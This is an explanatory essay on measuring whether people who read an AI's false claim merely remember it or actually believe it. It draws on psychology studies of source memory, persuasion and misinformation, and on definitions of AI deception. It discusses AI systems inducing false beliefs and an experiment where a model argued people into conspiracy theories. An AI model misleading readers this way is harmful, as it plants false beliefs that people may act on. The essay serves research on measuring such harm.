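# Distinguishing recall of what an AI said from belief in what it said

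## What is the difference between remembering an AI's claim and believing it?

Remembering an AI's claim means knowing that the AI made it, while believing the claim means taking it to be true. People often do one without the other, which makes it harder for research on deceptive AI to measure how much misleading output harms the people who read it. In a typical experiment, participants read an answer containing a false claim from an AI system, usually a chatbot. When researchers later ask about the subject, some participants repeat the claim. They may believe it, or they may only be reporting what they read, and their words can be the same in both cases.

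Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, in research on eyewitnesses, false childhood memories and fake news. Much of the evidence still comes from that research, and it is often a matter of judgement how well it applies to AI answers.

In an invented example, an AI assistant tells readers that a painkiller starts to work in ten minutes. The leaflet in the packet gives the correct figure, which is forty minutes. Later, a researcher asks the readers, "How fast does the painkiller work?", and a participant named Ruth replies, "Ten minutes."

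### From exposure to answer

Several things happen between the moment Ruth sees the claim and the moment she replies, and each can go wrong separately.

The first step is exposure, when an assistant's answer appears on a reader's screen with a label showing that an AI wrote it. Labels are easy to miss. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults in Germany short, accurate nutrition texts from ChatGPT. For about half of the participants, a sentence directly under the text named ChatGPT as the author. Only 41.5% of that group could report the source afterwards. They were asked after rating the text and drafting a message to a friend about it, so the rest include both people who never noticed the sentence and people who forgot it within minutes.

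Understanding an AI's answer means grasping what it claims. Ruth, for example, correctly reads that the pill first takes effect ten minutes after it is swallowed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study with real AI output, suggests that this step is not trivial. In 19.3% of trials, participants moved their belief away from the side the AI had taken. They did so in 75% of the trials where they had misread which side that was, compared with 13% of those where they had read it correctly. A fair part of what looks like resistance to an AI may therefore be people following what they wrongly thought it had said.

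Memory for a claim has two parts. Item memory is Ruth's memory of having met the ten-minute claim before, and source memory is her memory that it came from the assistant. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) applies this old distinction to work with chatbots. Its 184 participants developed ideas alone or with a chatbot, and a week later they were asked separately whether they had worked on each idea and whether the AI had a part in it. The gap between item and source memory can be extreme for statements that people only read, rather than help to produce. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) put recognition of such statements at 0.79 and memory for AI authorship at 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who remembers the claim but not its origin may then make a source-monitoring error, crediting the claim to the wrong origin, such as the leaflet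 or general knowledge.

Belief differs in kind from either memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Some philosophers identify belief with a set of dispositions: to assent to the claim, to show surprise if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it, and to rely on it in making plans. Others think belief requires a representation that is not only stored in the mind but also ready for use in reasoning and decisions. On both views, someone who believes a claim is prepared to reason and act on it. If Ruth believes the claim, she expects relief after ten minutes, concludes after twenty that the pill has failed, and perhaps takes another. If she remembers the figure only as something an assistant once said, none of this follows.

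Finally, Ruth gives an answer. If she says the claim is true, she endorses it, which is evidence that she believes it, but she could endorse it without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for assent to reflect belief, the person has to understand the words and want to reveal her real opinion. Its example of someone who did not want to is a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thought Stalin's purges were wrong. Survey participants have much less to fear, but they can also give answers that don't match their opinions.

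These steps do not always depend on the ones before them. In particular, a person can still believe a claim after forgetting where it came from.

### Four combinations, and a fifth person

Ruth remembers that the assistant said ten minutes, and she believes it.

Owen remembers it equally well and does not believe it. He has taken this painkiller for years and knows that it needs forty minutes.

Marta has forgotten the assistant, but she remembers the figure and believes it. If a researcher pressed her for a source, she might say she had read the leaflet.

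Piotr has forgotten the assistant too, and he has no belief that the drug works in ten minutes. The claim may have left almost no trace in his memory, or he may have doubted it when he read it and then forgotten the whole episode.

Remembering and believing concern different facts here. Ruth and Owen correctly remember that the assistant said the drug works in ten minutes, but Ruth and Marta are wrong to believe that it does. The correct answer to an attribution question ("What did the assistant say?") is therefore "ten minutes", while the correct answer to a truth question ("What is in fact the case?") is "forty", and Owen can answer both correctly.

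Memory researchers have long had names for similar states in people's memories of their own lives. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* distinguishes believed memories from two other states. People believe in some events without remembering them, such as their own first birthday party. In a non-believed memory, someone vividly recollects an event but no longer thinks it happened. The parallel with AI answers is imperfect, because someone with a non-believed memory doubts the event itself, whereas Owen has no doubt that the assistant spoke. Still, the finding that recollection and belief respond to different things carries over. The features of a memory that predict how strongly people recollect an event, such as its perceptual detail, do not predict how firmly they believe in it.

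A study of fake news gives some idea of how common each combination of memory and belief is. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and telling them the stories were false. At the end of the follow-up, the researchers explained again that the stories were fabricated and asked participants whether they had a memory of each one and whether they believed it. For a story linking the Irish contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica, 11.52% reported both memory and belief, 24.63% memory without belief, 10.05% belief without memory, and 53.79% neither. For a story about chilli peppers slowing the virus, 20.25% reported memory without belief and 1.8% reported both.

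All four combinations occur, but these percentages are a poor guide to what people would remember and believe after reading an AI's answer. Participants had just learned that the stories were false, which makes them less likely to be counted as believers. And "memory" here meant having met the story before the study, even if they didn't know who had told it. Their responses before that last explanation are more informative. Participants reported more memories of the stories they had already seen a week earlier than of new ones, yet they rated the old ones as less true (18.88 against 22.06 on a scale from 0 to 100), presumably because they had already heard that those stories were false.

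The four combinations leave out when a belief began. Helen, a fifth participant, already believed before the study that the painkiller worked in ten minutes, because a neighbour had told her so. The assistant then told her the same thing. Her false belief after the study matches the AI's claim exactly, but it came from the neighbour, whether or not she remembers the assistant.

### What a study of deception has to count

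Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls "deceive" an achievement verb because, on the traditional definition, a person has been deceived only if they hold a false belief as a result. The assistant told Owen something false, but it did not deceive him, because he remembers the claim without believing it.

Definitions of deception written for AI also include false beliefs. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. They do not require the AI itself to have beliefs or goals. A 2025 survey with the same main title, *AI Deception*, likewise describes systems that induce false beliefs for outcomes that benefit the system.

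Disputes about deception are mostly about the deceiver. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts philosophers' disagreement over whether a person can deceive by accident. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the definition by Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone, since a model may repeat a misconception only because its training made the false wording likely. That objection is fair if the question is what happened in the model, but it matters much less for the reader with the pill in her hand, whose false belief is the same whether the assistant meant to deceive her or repeated an error from a web page.

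Some evidence from outside AI research suggests that belief also changes behaviour more than memory does. In experiments summarised by Greene and Murphy, researchers falsely suggested to people that a certain food had once made them ill. Those who believed the suggestion were more likely to change their behaviour than those who only remembered the supposed illness. Memory was still relevant in the first round of the COVID-19 study, where fake stories had stronger effects on the intentions of people who reported a memory of the events than on those of people who had only seen the story.

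The thing to measure is therefore the induced false belief: a false belief that a person holds because of the AI's output and would not otherwise hold. Nobody can observe directly what Ruth would have believed otherwise. Researchers get around this by comparing groups:

*share with an induced false belief = share of the exposed group that believes the claim − share of the control group that believes it*

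Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 100 people to read the assistant's answer about the painkiller and 100 to read an answer about something unrelated. If 30 people in the exposed group and 12 in the control group believe the ten-minute claim, the estimated effect of the answer on belief is 18 percentage points. The 12 are people like Helen. Because the assignment is random, the exposed group should contain about 12 such people too, and the subtraction removes them without the researcher having to identify them.

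*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment of this type with 789 American adults, although its aim was to lower false beliefs. Half of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI, a quarter read fixed information, and a quarter talked with the same AI about something irrelevant. Researchers can instead measure each person's belief before and after. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) did this with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and then talked to a model that argued for it or against it. The study had no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about another topic. Omitting the control group seems reasonable where that holds, and measuring belief before and after also gives Helen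 a score of zero. However, it requires asking about the claim beforehand, which in the painkiller study might alert readers to the figure that the researcher hopes they will read naturally.

The subtraction also depends on what the control group reads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing someone to *persist* in a false belief can count as deception if she would otherwise have given it up. Suppose the control group reads an answer with the correct figure of forty minutes. People like Helen, who already held the false belief, may change their minds in that group but will not in the exposed group, so the difference includes false beliefs that the assistant sustained. If the control group reads an unrelated answer, the difference does not include those beliefs. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they differ in what they assume people would otherwise have read.

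Any such estimate has two further limits. It is a net figure, so readers whom the assistant dissuaded from believing the claim cancel out readers whom it persuaded. It also counts only false beliefs, so it omits anyone who knew the correct number beforehand and is now unsure. Some philosophers count that loss of a true belief as deception too.

### What "ten minutes" can mean

The comparison requires knowing what people believe, but the researcher has only their answers. Someone who has just read a text about a painkiller can reasonably take "How fast does the painkiller work?" either as a truth question or as a question about the text, as in a reading test at school. Because the question is ambiguous, all five people in the example might give the same answer.

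| Participant | Remembers that the assistant said it | Believes it | Why the reply is "ten minutes" | Induced false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | She says what she takes to be true | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | He reports what the text said | No |
| Marta | No | Yes | She says what she takes to be true | Yes |
| Piotr | No | No | He guesses, and the figure feels familiar | No |
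| Helen | Either | Yes, since before the study | She says what she has always thought | No |

Misreadings of this kind have happened in practice, although the clearest case did not involve AI and ran in the opposite direction, with beliefs mistaken for memories. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of false-memory research, describes a study about film footage of the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. No such footage exists, yet two-thirds of the participants seemed to say that they remembered it. Closer questioning revealed that 80% of them meant that they believed it existed.

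In the painkiller case, a researcher could mistake memories for beliefs, and a control group does not prevent this mistake. Its members never saw the assistant's claim, so they can include people like Helen but not people like Owen. Subtracting the control group's answers therefore removes people like Helen from the estimate but still counts people like Owen.

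## Can a person take in a claim without believing it?

People can understand a claim and remember it later without believing it. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with doctored videos. Experiments with magazine articles and a mock trial are less direct because they tested people's memory of one thing and their opinion of another. Psychologists disagree about how people reject a claim, and one influential theory holds that everyone who understands a claim believes it at first, if only briefly. Hardly any of the evidence involves AI output.

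### Equal learning, unequal persuasion

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a history course at Yale a booklet of four articles on questions then in the news, such as whether a practical atomic submarine could be built yet. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students had rated trustworthy in an earlier survey, and others saw the name of the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

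In that survey, five days before the reading, the students had also given their opinions on the four questions. Right after reading, they gave their opinions again and took a quiz on the facts in the articles. They answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly when they trusted the source and 81.5% when they did not, a gap that chance could easily produce. Opinion change differed much more. The percentage who moved towards an article's conclusion, minus the percentage who moved away from it, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

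The submarine article gave the sharpest contrast. Students who read it under Pravda's name did slightly better on the quiz than those who read it under Oppenheimer's (3.72 against 3.48 out of four), but their net shift in opinion was zero, compared with 36.0% for Oppenheimer's readers. On the future of cinemas, though, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did. The main analysis includes only 61 students, so the results for single topics are uncertain.

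Hovland and Weiss sum up the attitude of the distrustful reader as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Their experiment doesn't quite prove that, because the quiz and the opinion questions covered different things. The quiz asked about facts in the articles, and the opinion questions asked about the conclusions. Hovland and Weiss had written two opposite versions of each article from essentially the same facts, so a student could believe every fact and still reject the conclusion. What the experiment does establish is that people can learn the contents of a text equally well and differ widely in how far it persuades them. (Four weeks later the difference in opinion had almost vanished, which may have to do with how people forget sources.)

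### Reception and yielding

The social psychologist William McGuire built this difference into a model of persuasion. In its long form, which The Communication Initiative summarises, a message has to get through twelve steps, and comprehending it and yielding to it are separate steps. The short form has two factors. *Reception* covers attention and comprehension, as *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) defines it, and *yielding* means accepting the position that the message advocates:

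*probability of opinion change = probability of reception × probability of yielding*

The second probability applies only to people who have received the message. Suppose 60% of readers take in the assistant's claim that the painkiller works in ten minutes, and a third of those accept it. Then 20% of all readers believe the claim (0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20). If everyone who took it in still remembers it, another 40% remember it without believing it.

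The same 20% can come from very different readers:

| Invented group of readers | Take the claim in | Share of those who accept it | Believe it | Remember it without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 1/3 | 20% | 40% |
| Hurried and trusting | 25% | 4/5 | 20% | 5% |
| Careful and sceptical | 80% | 1/4 | 20% | 60% |

If a researcher asked only what the assistant said, 80% of the careful readers and 25% of the hurried ones would answer "ten minutes". The careful readers would look more than three times as misled, although the assistant had misled both groups equally.

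McGuire's separation of the factors is useful because one trait can push them in opposite directions. Intelligent readers may understand more of a message and also find more wrong with it. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* attributes the effect of competence mainly to differences in how much people argue back, and its abstract describes an effect through reception as unlikely. Political scientists have used the same two steps. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended them to citizens who receive two opposing streams of messages. Someone who reads both the assistant's answer and the leaflet is in the same position.

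The formula is a simplification that leaves out what people remember later, so McGuire's long form is better for that. In the long form, a person who has yielded then stores the message, the new opinion or both. Marta believes the ten-minute figure but has forgotten that it came from the assistant, so she has kept the opinion and lost part of the message.

### How well does recall predict opinion?

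*Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) reviewed studies of whether people who remember more of a message agree with it more, as they should if what they remember is what persuades them. Memory and agreement both faded over time, but among people tested after the same delay, the correlation between the two was weak and inconsistent.

Greenwald suspected that people's own thoughts about a message persuade them more than its contents do. His student Robert Love tested this with 68 people, who read an argument either for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the US Secretary of State. They wrote a one-sentence reaction after each of three paragraphs. Love then measured their opinions and asked them to recall the three main points and their own reactions, immediately and again a week later. With their original opinions held constant,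 their later opinions had an average correlation of .52 with how favourable their written reactions had been, .30 with the reactions they could recall and .03 with the points they could recall.

The samples are small, at about 34 people per topic, so a modest link between memory and opinion could easily go unnoticed. The recall score runs only from zero to three, which leaves little room for people to differ. Asking for written reactions may also have made participants think harder about the text than they normally would.

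A second experiment avoids some of these problems because Greenwald and his assistants controlled what people remembered. Three groups, 55 people in all, read the same 12 arguments about American foreign aid, six for it and six against. One group had to learn the arguments in favour, another the arguments against, and the third all 12. Those who learned one side later recalled an average of 3.0 of its arguments and only 0.3 of the other side's. Yet the three groups' opinions did not differ, either immediately or a week later. When other participants read only one side, their opinions did follow what they had read. Apparently, seeing that the other side had credible arguments, even ones they could hardly remember, was enough to keep people from favouring the side they had learned.

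With AI answers, this suggests that Owen's reaction on reading the claim ("it has never been that quick for me") is a better guide to his belief than his ability to repeat it. But a belief about a figure depends on memory more than an opinion on foreign aid does. Someone can still support foreign aid after forgetting every argument for it, but nobody can still believe that a drug works in ten minutes after forgetting the number. At most they keep a vaguer belief that the drug is fast. Believing a specific factual claim therefore requires remembering at least what was claimed, though people can easily remember a claim they don't believe.

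### Removing the belief and leaving the memory

Researchers have also changed people's beliefs about an event while leaving much of their memory of it intact. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, filmed 20 people as they copied a researcher's simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table. After each participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions and edited the footage so that the participant seemed to sit opposite, watching. Two days later, participants saw a video that mixed these fake clips with real ones. They rated, on eight-point scales, how strongly they remembered performing each action and how strongly they believed they had. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked for both ratings again.

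| Average rating | Fake actions, before the explanation | Fake actions, after it | Actions neither performed nor suggested, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 5.93 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Memory | 5.78 | 3.73 | 2.55 |

The explanation eliminated the video's effect on belief but only reduced its effect on memory. Participants rated their memory of a fake action higher than their belief in it for 15% of the fake actions before the explanation and 42.5% afterwards.

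Such non-believed memories also arise outside the laboratory. Clark and colleagues cite a survey of 1,593 undergraduates in which nearly a quarter reported remembering an event they did not believe had happened. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as an infant, and the memory stayed with him after he learned his nanny had made the story up.

The sample of 20 is small, and participants who had just heard that a clip was fake had an obvious reason to give a low belief rating, whatever they really thought. This demand effect may account for some of the drop in belief ratings. It explains the whole pattern less convincingly, because people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have lowered their memory ratings just as far.

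A bigger difficulty is that these participants were remembering their own actions. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) explain in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* that recollecting an event means re-experiencing it with vivid images. Reading "ten minutes" on a screen leaves no vivid image of a drug at work. Still, a correction to an assistant's claim can plausibly also affect belief much more than memory, so readers who have learned that the assistant was wrong may still be able to repeat what it said.

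Good memory may even help people reject a claim. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections* (Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim, 2022) uses a theory that repeating a false headline makes it feel familiar, and so more believable, unless people also recollect that someone corrected it. If that is right, a participant who can recall both the assistant's claim and its correction is among the least likely to believe the claim.

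### False details in a mock trial

Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which 275 people acted as jurors. Each read the transcript of a sexual assault trial, rated the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility, and then discussed the case by text with two computer-controlled jurors, whose script contained four false details. In one condition, the details favoured the prosecution. For instance, both simulated jurors said that the complainant and the defendant had known each other for two weeks, instead of the four weeks given in the transcript. In another, the details favoured the defence, and the simulated jurors said six weeks. In a third, the two simulated jurors contradicted each other.

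Participants then repeated their ratings and took a memory test, in which they said whether each of 24 details came from the trial, the discussion, both or neither. They wrongly attributed false details to the trial at a rate of 0.27 when the details favoured the prosecution, 0.13 when they favoured the defence and 0.16 when the jurors disagreed. If the details had shaped people's view of the case, the first group should also have moved further towards the prosecution. Xie measured this with a composite of the changes in the guilt and credibility ratings. The first two groups differed by 0.028 standard-deviation units (95% interval -0.236 to 0.292). Participants who reported more false details in free recall did not clearly shift more either, with an estimate of 0.070 units per detail (interval -0.098 to 0.238).

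Participants judged the case as a whole, and nobody asked them whether they believed each detail, so the experiment does not prove that people remembered false details without believing them. Someone who attributes "two weeks" to the transcript has made a source-monitoring error and presumably believes that a witness said it. Some of these jurors probably held false beliefs about the evidence, which made little difference to their view of the defendant. Whether two people had known each other for two weeks or six may not matter much to a question of guilt.

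The result also does not show that the two groups judged the case alike, because a non-significant difference does not prove equality. For other data in the same paper, Xie tested whether an effect was small enough to ignore, with a limit of 0.20 standard deviations in either direction. He did not run this test on the jurors' judgements, and the difference between the groups would probably have failed it, because the test's 90% interval would run from about -0.19 to 0.25, which exceeds the upper limit.

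The false details came from simulated jurors with a script, and an AI assistant may be more or less persuasive than a fellow juror. Xie's other data come from two Japanese experiments, with 787 and 860 participants, in which people sentenced a fictional killer after reading that a judge and an AI disagreed about sending the killer to prison. Swapping which of them had recommended prison changed the sentences by 0.036 and -0.238 points on an eight-point scale, and neither change was statistically significant. Mitigating facts lowered the sentences by 1.763 and 2.367 points. These participants showed no clear sign of discounting an AI's advice as the Yale students had discounted Pravda. However, they read only a bare recommendation labeled as the AI's, not an answer written by an AI.

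### Gilbert's argument that understanding includes believing

McGuire's formula assumes that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. The way people ordinarily talk about belief also suggests that understanding is neutral and that belief or doubt comes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one person can doubt the same proposition that another hopes or believes is true.

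The psychologist Daniel Gilbert rejected this view, which he traced to Descartes, in favour of one he found in Spinoza, that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, explain the difference with a library. If the librarians give fiction and non-fiction different labels, a book with no label is one they haven't dealt with yet. If they label only the fiction, a novel they haven't reached looks like non-fiction. Gilbert thought the mind works in the second way, labelling only the claims it rejects.

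The two pictures make different predictions about interruptions. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they understand a claim should leave them believing false claims, but it should not make them doubt true ones. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told participants they were learning Hopi words. A statement such as "A tica is a fox" appeared for eight seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, participants also had to respond to a signal as fast as they could, which interrupted their thinking. When participants later judged the statements, interruptions had made them more likely to mistake false statements for true ones, but no more likely to mistake true statements for false ones.

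Mistakes about invented vocabulary have no consequences, so Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone next studied decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). In two of its three experiments, participants read about a criminal defendant and decided on a prison sentence. They read reports of robberies with true statements in black and false ones in red, so they knew which to ignore (Marsh and Yang, 2017). Some had to do a second task while they read. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a forum essay, gives the results. Participants without the second task gave 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look better. Distracted participants gave 5.83 years when the false statements made the crime look better and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. In the third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect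 on how much participants liked a student.

This is the strongest case against separating recall from belief, because the participants used claims that they had been free to reject. If Gilbert is right, even Owen believed for an instant that the painkiller works in ten minutes. But he could have rejected the claim immediately afterwards, and still remember it without believing it when a researcher questions him later. The theory implies that readers who are tired, busy or in a hurry are less likely to do this. It may apply especially to AI answers, because false sentences are not marked in red type and readers have to find them for themselves, but Gilbert's experiments did not test that.

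Critics have raised several objections to the theory. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence comes from made-up facts, such as statements about an imaginary animal called a "glark", which nobody has the knowledge to check. Owen can check the claim against what he already knows, so he may not need a separate, effortful step to see that it is wrong.

Another reply is that people learn little from hearing that some statements are false. A tica that is not a fox could be anything else, so there is almost nothing to remember. But if people hear that it is false that a certain man is patient, they can easily remember that he is impatient. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov used statements that are informative when false, and found that interruptions no longer made people remember them as true.

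In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested whether the mind labels only falsehoods or truths as well. Their participants read trivia statements from three sources: one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Participants who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered the always-right and always-wrong sources equally well. If they had labelled only falsehoods, they should have remembered the always-wrong source better, so the result suggests that they had noted truth as well as falsehood.

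Some of Gilbert's results also have a simpler explanation. An interrupted participant may remember the statement about the tica but not the word that followed it, and then guess "true". A distracted juror may likewise forget which sentences were red. Neither need have believed the claim while reading it. On balance, the idea that understanding always includes belief looks too strong. The weaker idea, that people with little time, attention or knowledge are more likely to end up believing what they read, survives most of the criticism. It is also the idea that matters to researchers, who can only ask people what they believe some time after they have read a claim.

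### Acting on a claim, and reasoning from its source

Gilbert took the prison sentences his participants recommended as evidence of what they believed. Some philosophers would hesitate to draw that inference, because people also act on claims they don't believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen contrasts belief, a feeling people can't choose to have, with acceptance, a policy they adopt voluntarily. He asks whether a jury's verdict should express what the jurors believe or what they accept. For example, a juror may privately believe that a defendant committed the crime but accept, for the purposes of the trial, that the prosecution has not proved it.

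Michael Bratman, writing around the same time, stressed that acceptance depends on context. A builder planning a job may take the highest estimate of every cost as given, yet bet on a lower total if a friend offers a wager. The builder has one belief about the likely cost but can sensibly accept different figures for different purposes.

An experiment can also lead people to act on a claim without believing it. Suppose a researcher asks Owen to read the assistant's answer and then plan when a patient should take the painkiller before a dental appointment. Owen may think he is supposed to use the answer and schedule the pill ten minutes ahead, even though he would still allow forty minutes at home. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of belief when participants have no reason to think the task requires them to go along with the AI.

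Ruth presents the opposite problem. She remembers what the assistant said, and her memory may be the very reason she believes it: "The AI said so, so it is probably true." This can be a sensible inference. Suppose that, before reading the answer, she thought there was a 20% chance that the painkiller works in ten minutes. She also thinks that the assistant would give this figure 90% of the time if it were correct and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to

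*(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69*

If she thought the assistant equally likely to give the figure either way, she would stay at 20%, however well she remembered the answer.

Ruth's memory and her belief are still different states, but the first supports the second. A researcher would miss her false belief by assuming that everyone who mentions the AI is only reporting its words. She may not have formed that belief while reading. She could remember the answer without having made up her mind about it, and draw the inference only when the researcher asks how fast the painkiller works.

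## Why do participants answer a question about the facts with what the AI said?

People may answer a factual question with an AI's claim for at least four reasons. They may think the researcher is checking whether they read the text. They may have no answer of their own and offer the AI's as a best guess. They may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Or they may believe the claim. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have argued about similar answers since the 1980s, and survey researchers have measured how much participants try to please them. None of the experiments described below used AI output.

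### Four routes to "ten minutes"

Owen knows that the painkiller needs forty minutes, but he could still say "ten minutes" for two reasons. He may think the question is a test of what he read, and sincerely give ten minutes as the right answer. Or he may understand that the question is about the drug but say "ten minutes" because he suspects the researcher wants people to repeat the assistant's figure. He doesn't believe the figure in either case, whereas Ruth says "ten minutes" because she believes it.

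Guessing is harder to classify. Suppose a new participant, Samir, has never heard of the painkiller. He remembers that the assistant said ten minutes and thinks there is a 30% chance that this is right. He gives no other time more than a 10% chance. "Ten minutes" is then his best answer, although he thinks it is probably wrong.

Samir doesn't take the claim to be true, so on a strict view he has no induced false belief. But the assistant did make him more confident in a false figure, which could affect what he does. He would check the figure if he had the leaflet in front of him, but with a headache and no leaflet, he might well plan around ten minutes because he has nothing better to go on. If his confidence were 90% instead of 30%, most people would say that he believed the claim, and there is no obvious point in between at which a guess becomes a belief. The least arbitrary solution is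 to record how confident he is, since counting him as a believer would overstate the assistant's effect on him and leaving him out would understate it.

### Hearing the question as a reading test

In his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating and use that assumption to work out what they mean. A cooperative speaker says what is relevant, gives as much information as the listener needs and doesn't say things she believes to be false. If a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is open and sells petrol, because her reply would otherwise be pointless.

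The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to surveys. Respondents can't ask a questionnaire what it means, so they look for clues in whatever else the researcher has given them. In one experiment, Ara Norenzayan and Schwarz asked people to explain a mass murder. Some questionnaires carried the letterhead of an institute for personality research, and others that of an institute for social research. People wrote more about the killer's personality when they thought personality researchers were asking, and more about his circumstances when they thought social scientists were. They all understood the words of the question, but they used the letterhead to work out which kind of answer would be useful.

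Someone who has just read an assistant's answer about a painkiller has stronger clues to what the researcher wants than a letterhead gives. The researcher chose to show the text, so it is presumably relevant to what comes next. The researcher also seems to know how fast the drug works, so can't be asking to find out. People know such questions from reading tests at school, where a pupil who answers from general knowledge may lose the mark. Owen could reasonably conclude that "forty minutes" would be a wrong answer, or at least an unhelpful one.

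If this account is right, participants should be most likely to treat the question as a reading test when it comes straight after the text and uses its words. They should be less likely to do so a week later, in a survey that also asks about drugs the assistant never mentioned.

The same conversational habits can also produce real beliefs. Cooperative speakers tell the truth, so participants may assume that a researcher would not hand them a false text without saying so. Ruth may believe the ten-minute claim partly for this reason. If so, her false belief is genuine, but she might not have formed it if she had read the same answer on her own phone, with no researcher seeming to vouch for it.

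### McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection

The best-known argument about wrong answers of this kind comes from research on the misinformation effect. In a typical experiment, participants watch slides of a theft in which a man handles a hammer. Some then read a neutral description of the theft, while others read one that mentions a screwdriver instead. Finally, they choose whether they saw a hammer or a screwdriver. Typically, about 70% of those who read the neutral description choose the hammer, compared with perhaps 40% of those who read about the screwdriver.

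Many psychologists concluded that the false description had harmed people's memory of the hammer, by overwriting it or making it harder to recall. In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza replied that people could get the same scores even if nobody's memory had been harmed.

Suppose 40% of participants remember the hammer, and the other 60% have forgotten it or never noticed it. In the group that read a neutral description, those 60% guess between two options and half of them are right, so the group scores 40% + 30% = 70%.

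In the misled group, 40% also remember the hammer. But suppose half of the rest remember reading about a screwdriver and so choose it. They make up 30% of the group, and all of them are wrong. The remaining 30% guess, and half of them are right. The score falls to 40% + 15% = 55%.

The score could fall further if some people remember both tools but choose the one in the description. If a quarter of those who remember the hammer do this, another 10% of the group choose the screwdriver and the score drops to 45%, even though these people still remember the hammer.

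McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the suggested detail from the options. In their modified test, participants choose between the hammer and an unmentioned tool, such as a wrench. People who would have picked the screwdriver only because they had read about it now have to guess, like the people who read a neutral description. People who remember the hammer but would have deferred to the description will now choose the hammer. The misled group should do worse only if the description has damaged memory.

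| Invented group | Correct when the choice is hammer or screwdriver | Correct when the choice is hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70% | 70% |
| Misled: half of those without a memory of the hammer adopt the screwdriver | 55% | 70% |
| The same, and a quarter of those who remember the hammer defer to the description | 45% | 70% |
| The same as the second row, but a quarter of those who remembered the hammer have lost that memory and adopt the screwdriver | 45% | 65% |

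The last two groups do equally badly on the ordinary test, although only one of them has memory damage. Researchers can distinguish them with the modified test. When McCloskey and Zaragoza used it, the misled participants did no worse than the others.

*Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held* (Loftus, Donders and colleagues, 1989) reports the same result for 204 students, using materials adapted from McCloskey and Zaragoza's. Students who took the ordinary test were right about 68% of the details they had not been misled about and 32% of those on which the description was false. Students who took the modified test were right about 64% and 68% respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce.

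A score of 32% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the false description clearly led some students to the wrong answer. By the arithmetic above, a score of 68% without misinformation means that about 36% of students remembered the original detail. If all the others had adopted the false detail, the misled score would have been 36%, close to the actual 32%. But it seems unlikely that they all did, so some students who remembered the original probably chose the false detail too. The researchers had given them a reason to do so by saying that a professor wrote the description after watching the slides very carefully. This calculation is rough because only 51 students took the ordinary test.

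### Replies from Loftus, Schooler and Belli

Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments had done much to establish the misinformation effect, objected that the modified test was not sensitive enough. In *The Fate of Memory*, Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) pointed out that many people guess correctly when there are only two options, which can hide a small loss of memory. In the table, 10% of the group lost their memory of the hammer, but the score on the modified test fell by only five points because half of those people guessed correctly. With four options, the same loss would lower the score by seven and a half points, from 55% to 47.5%.

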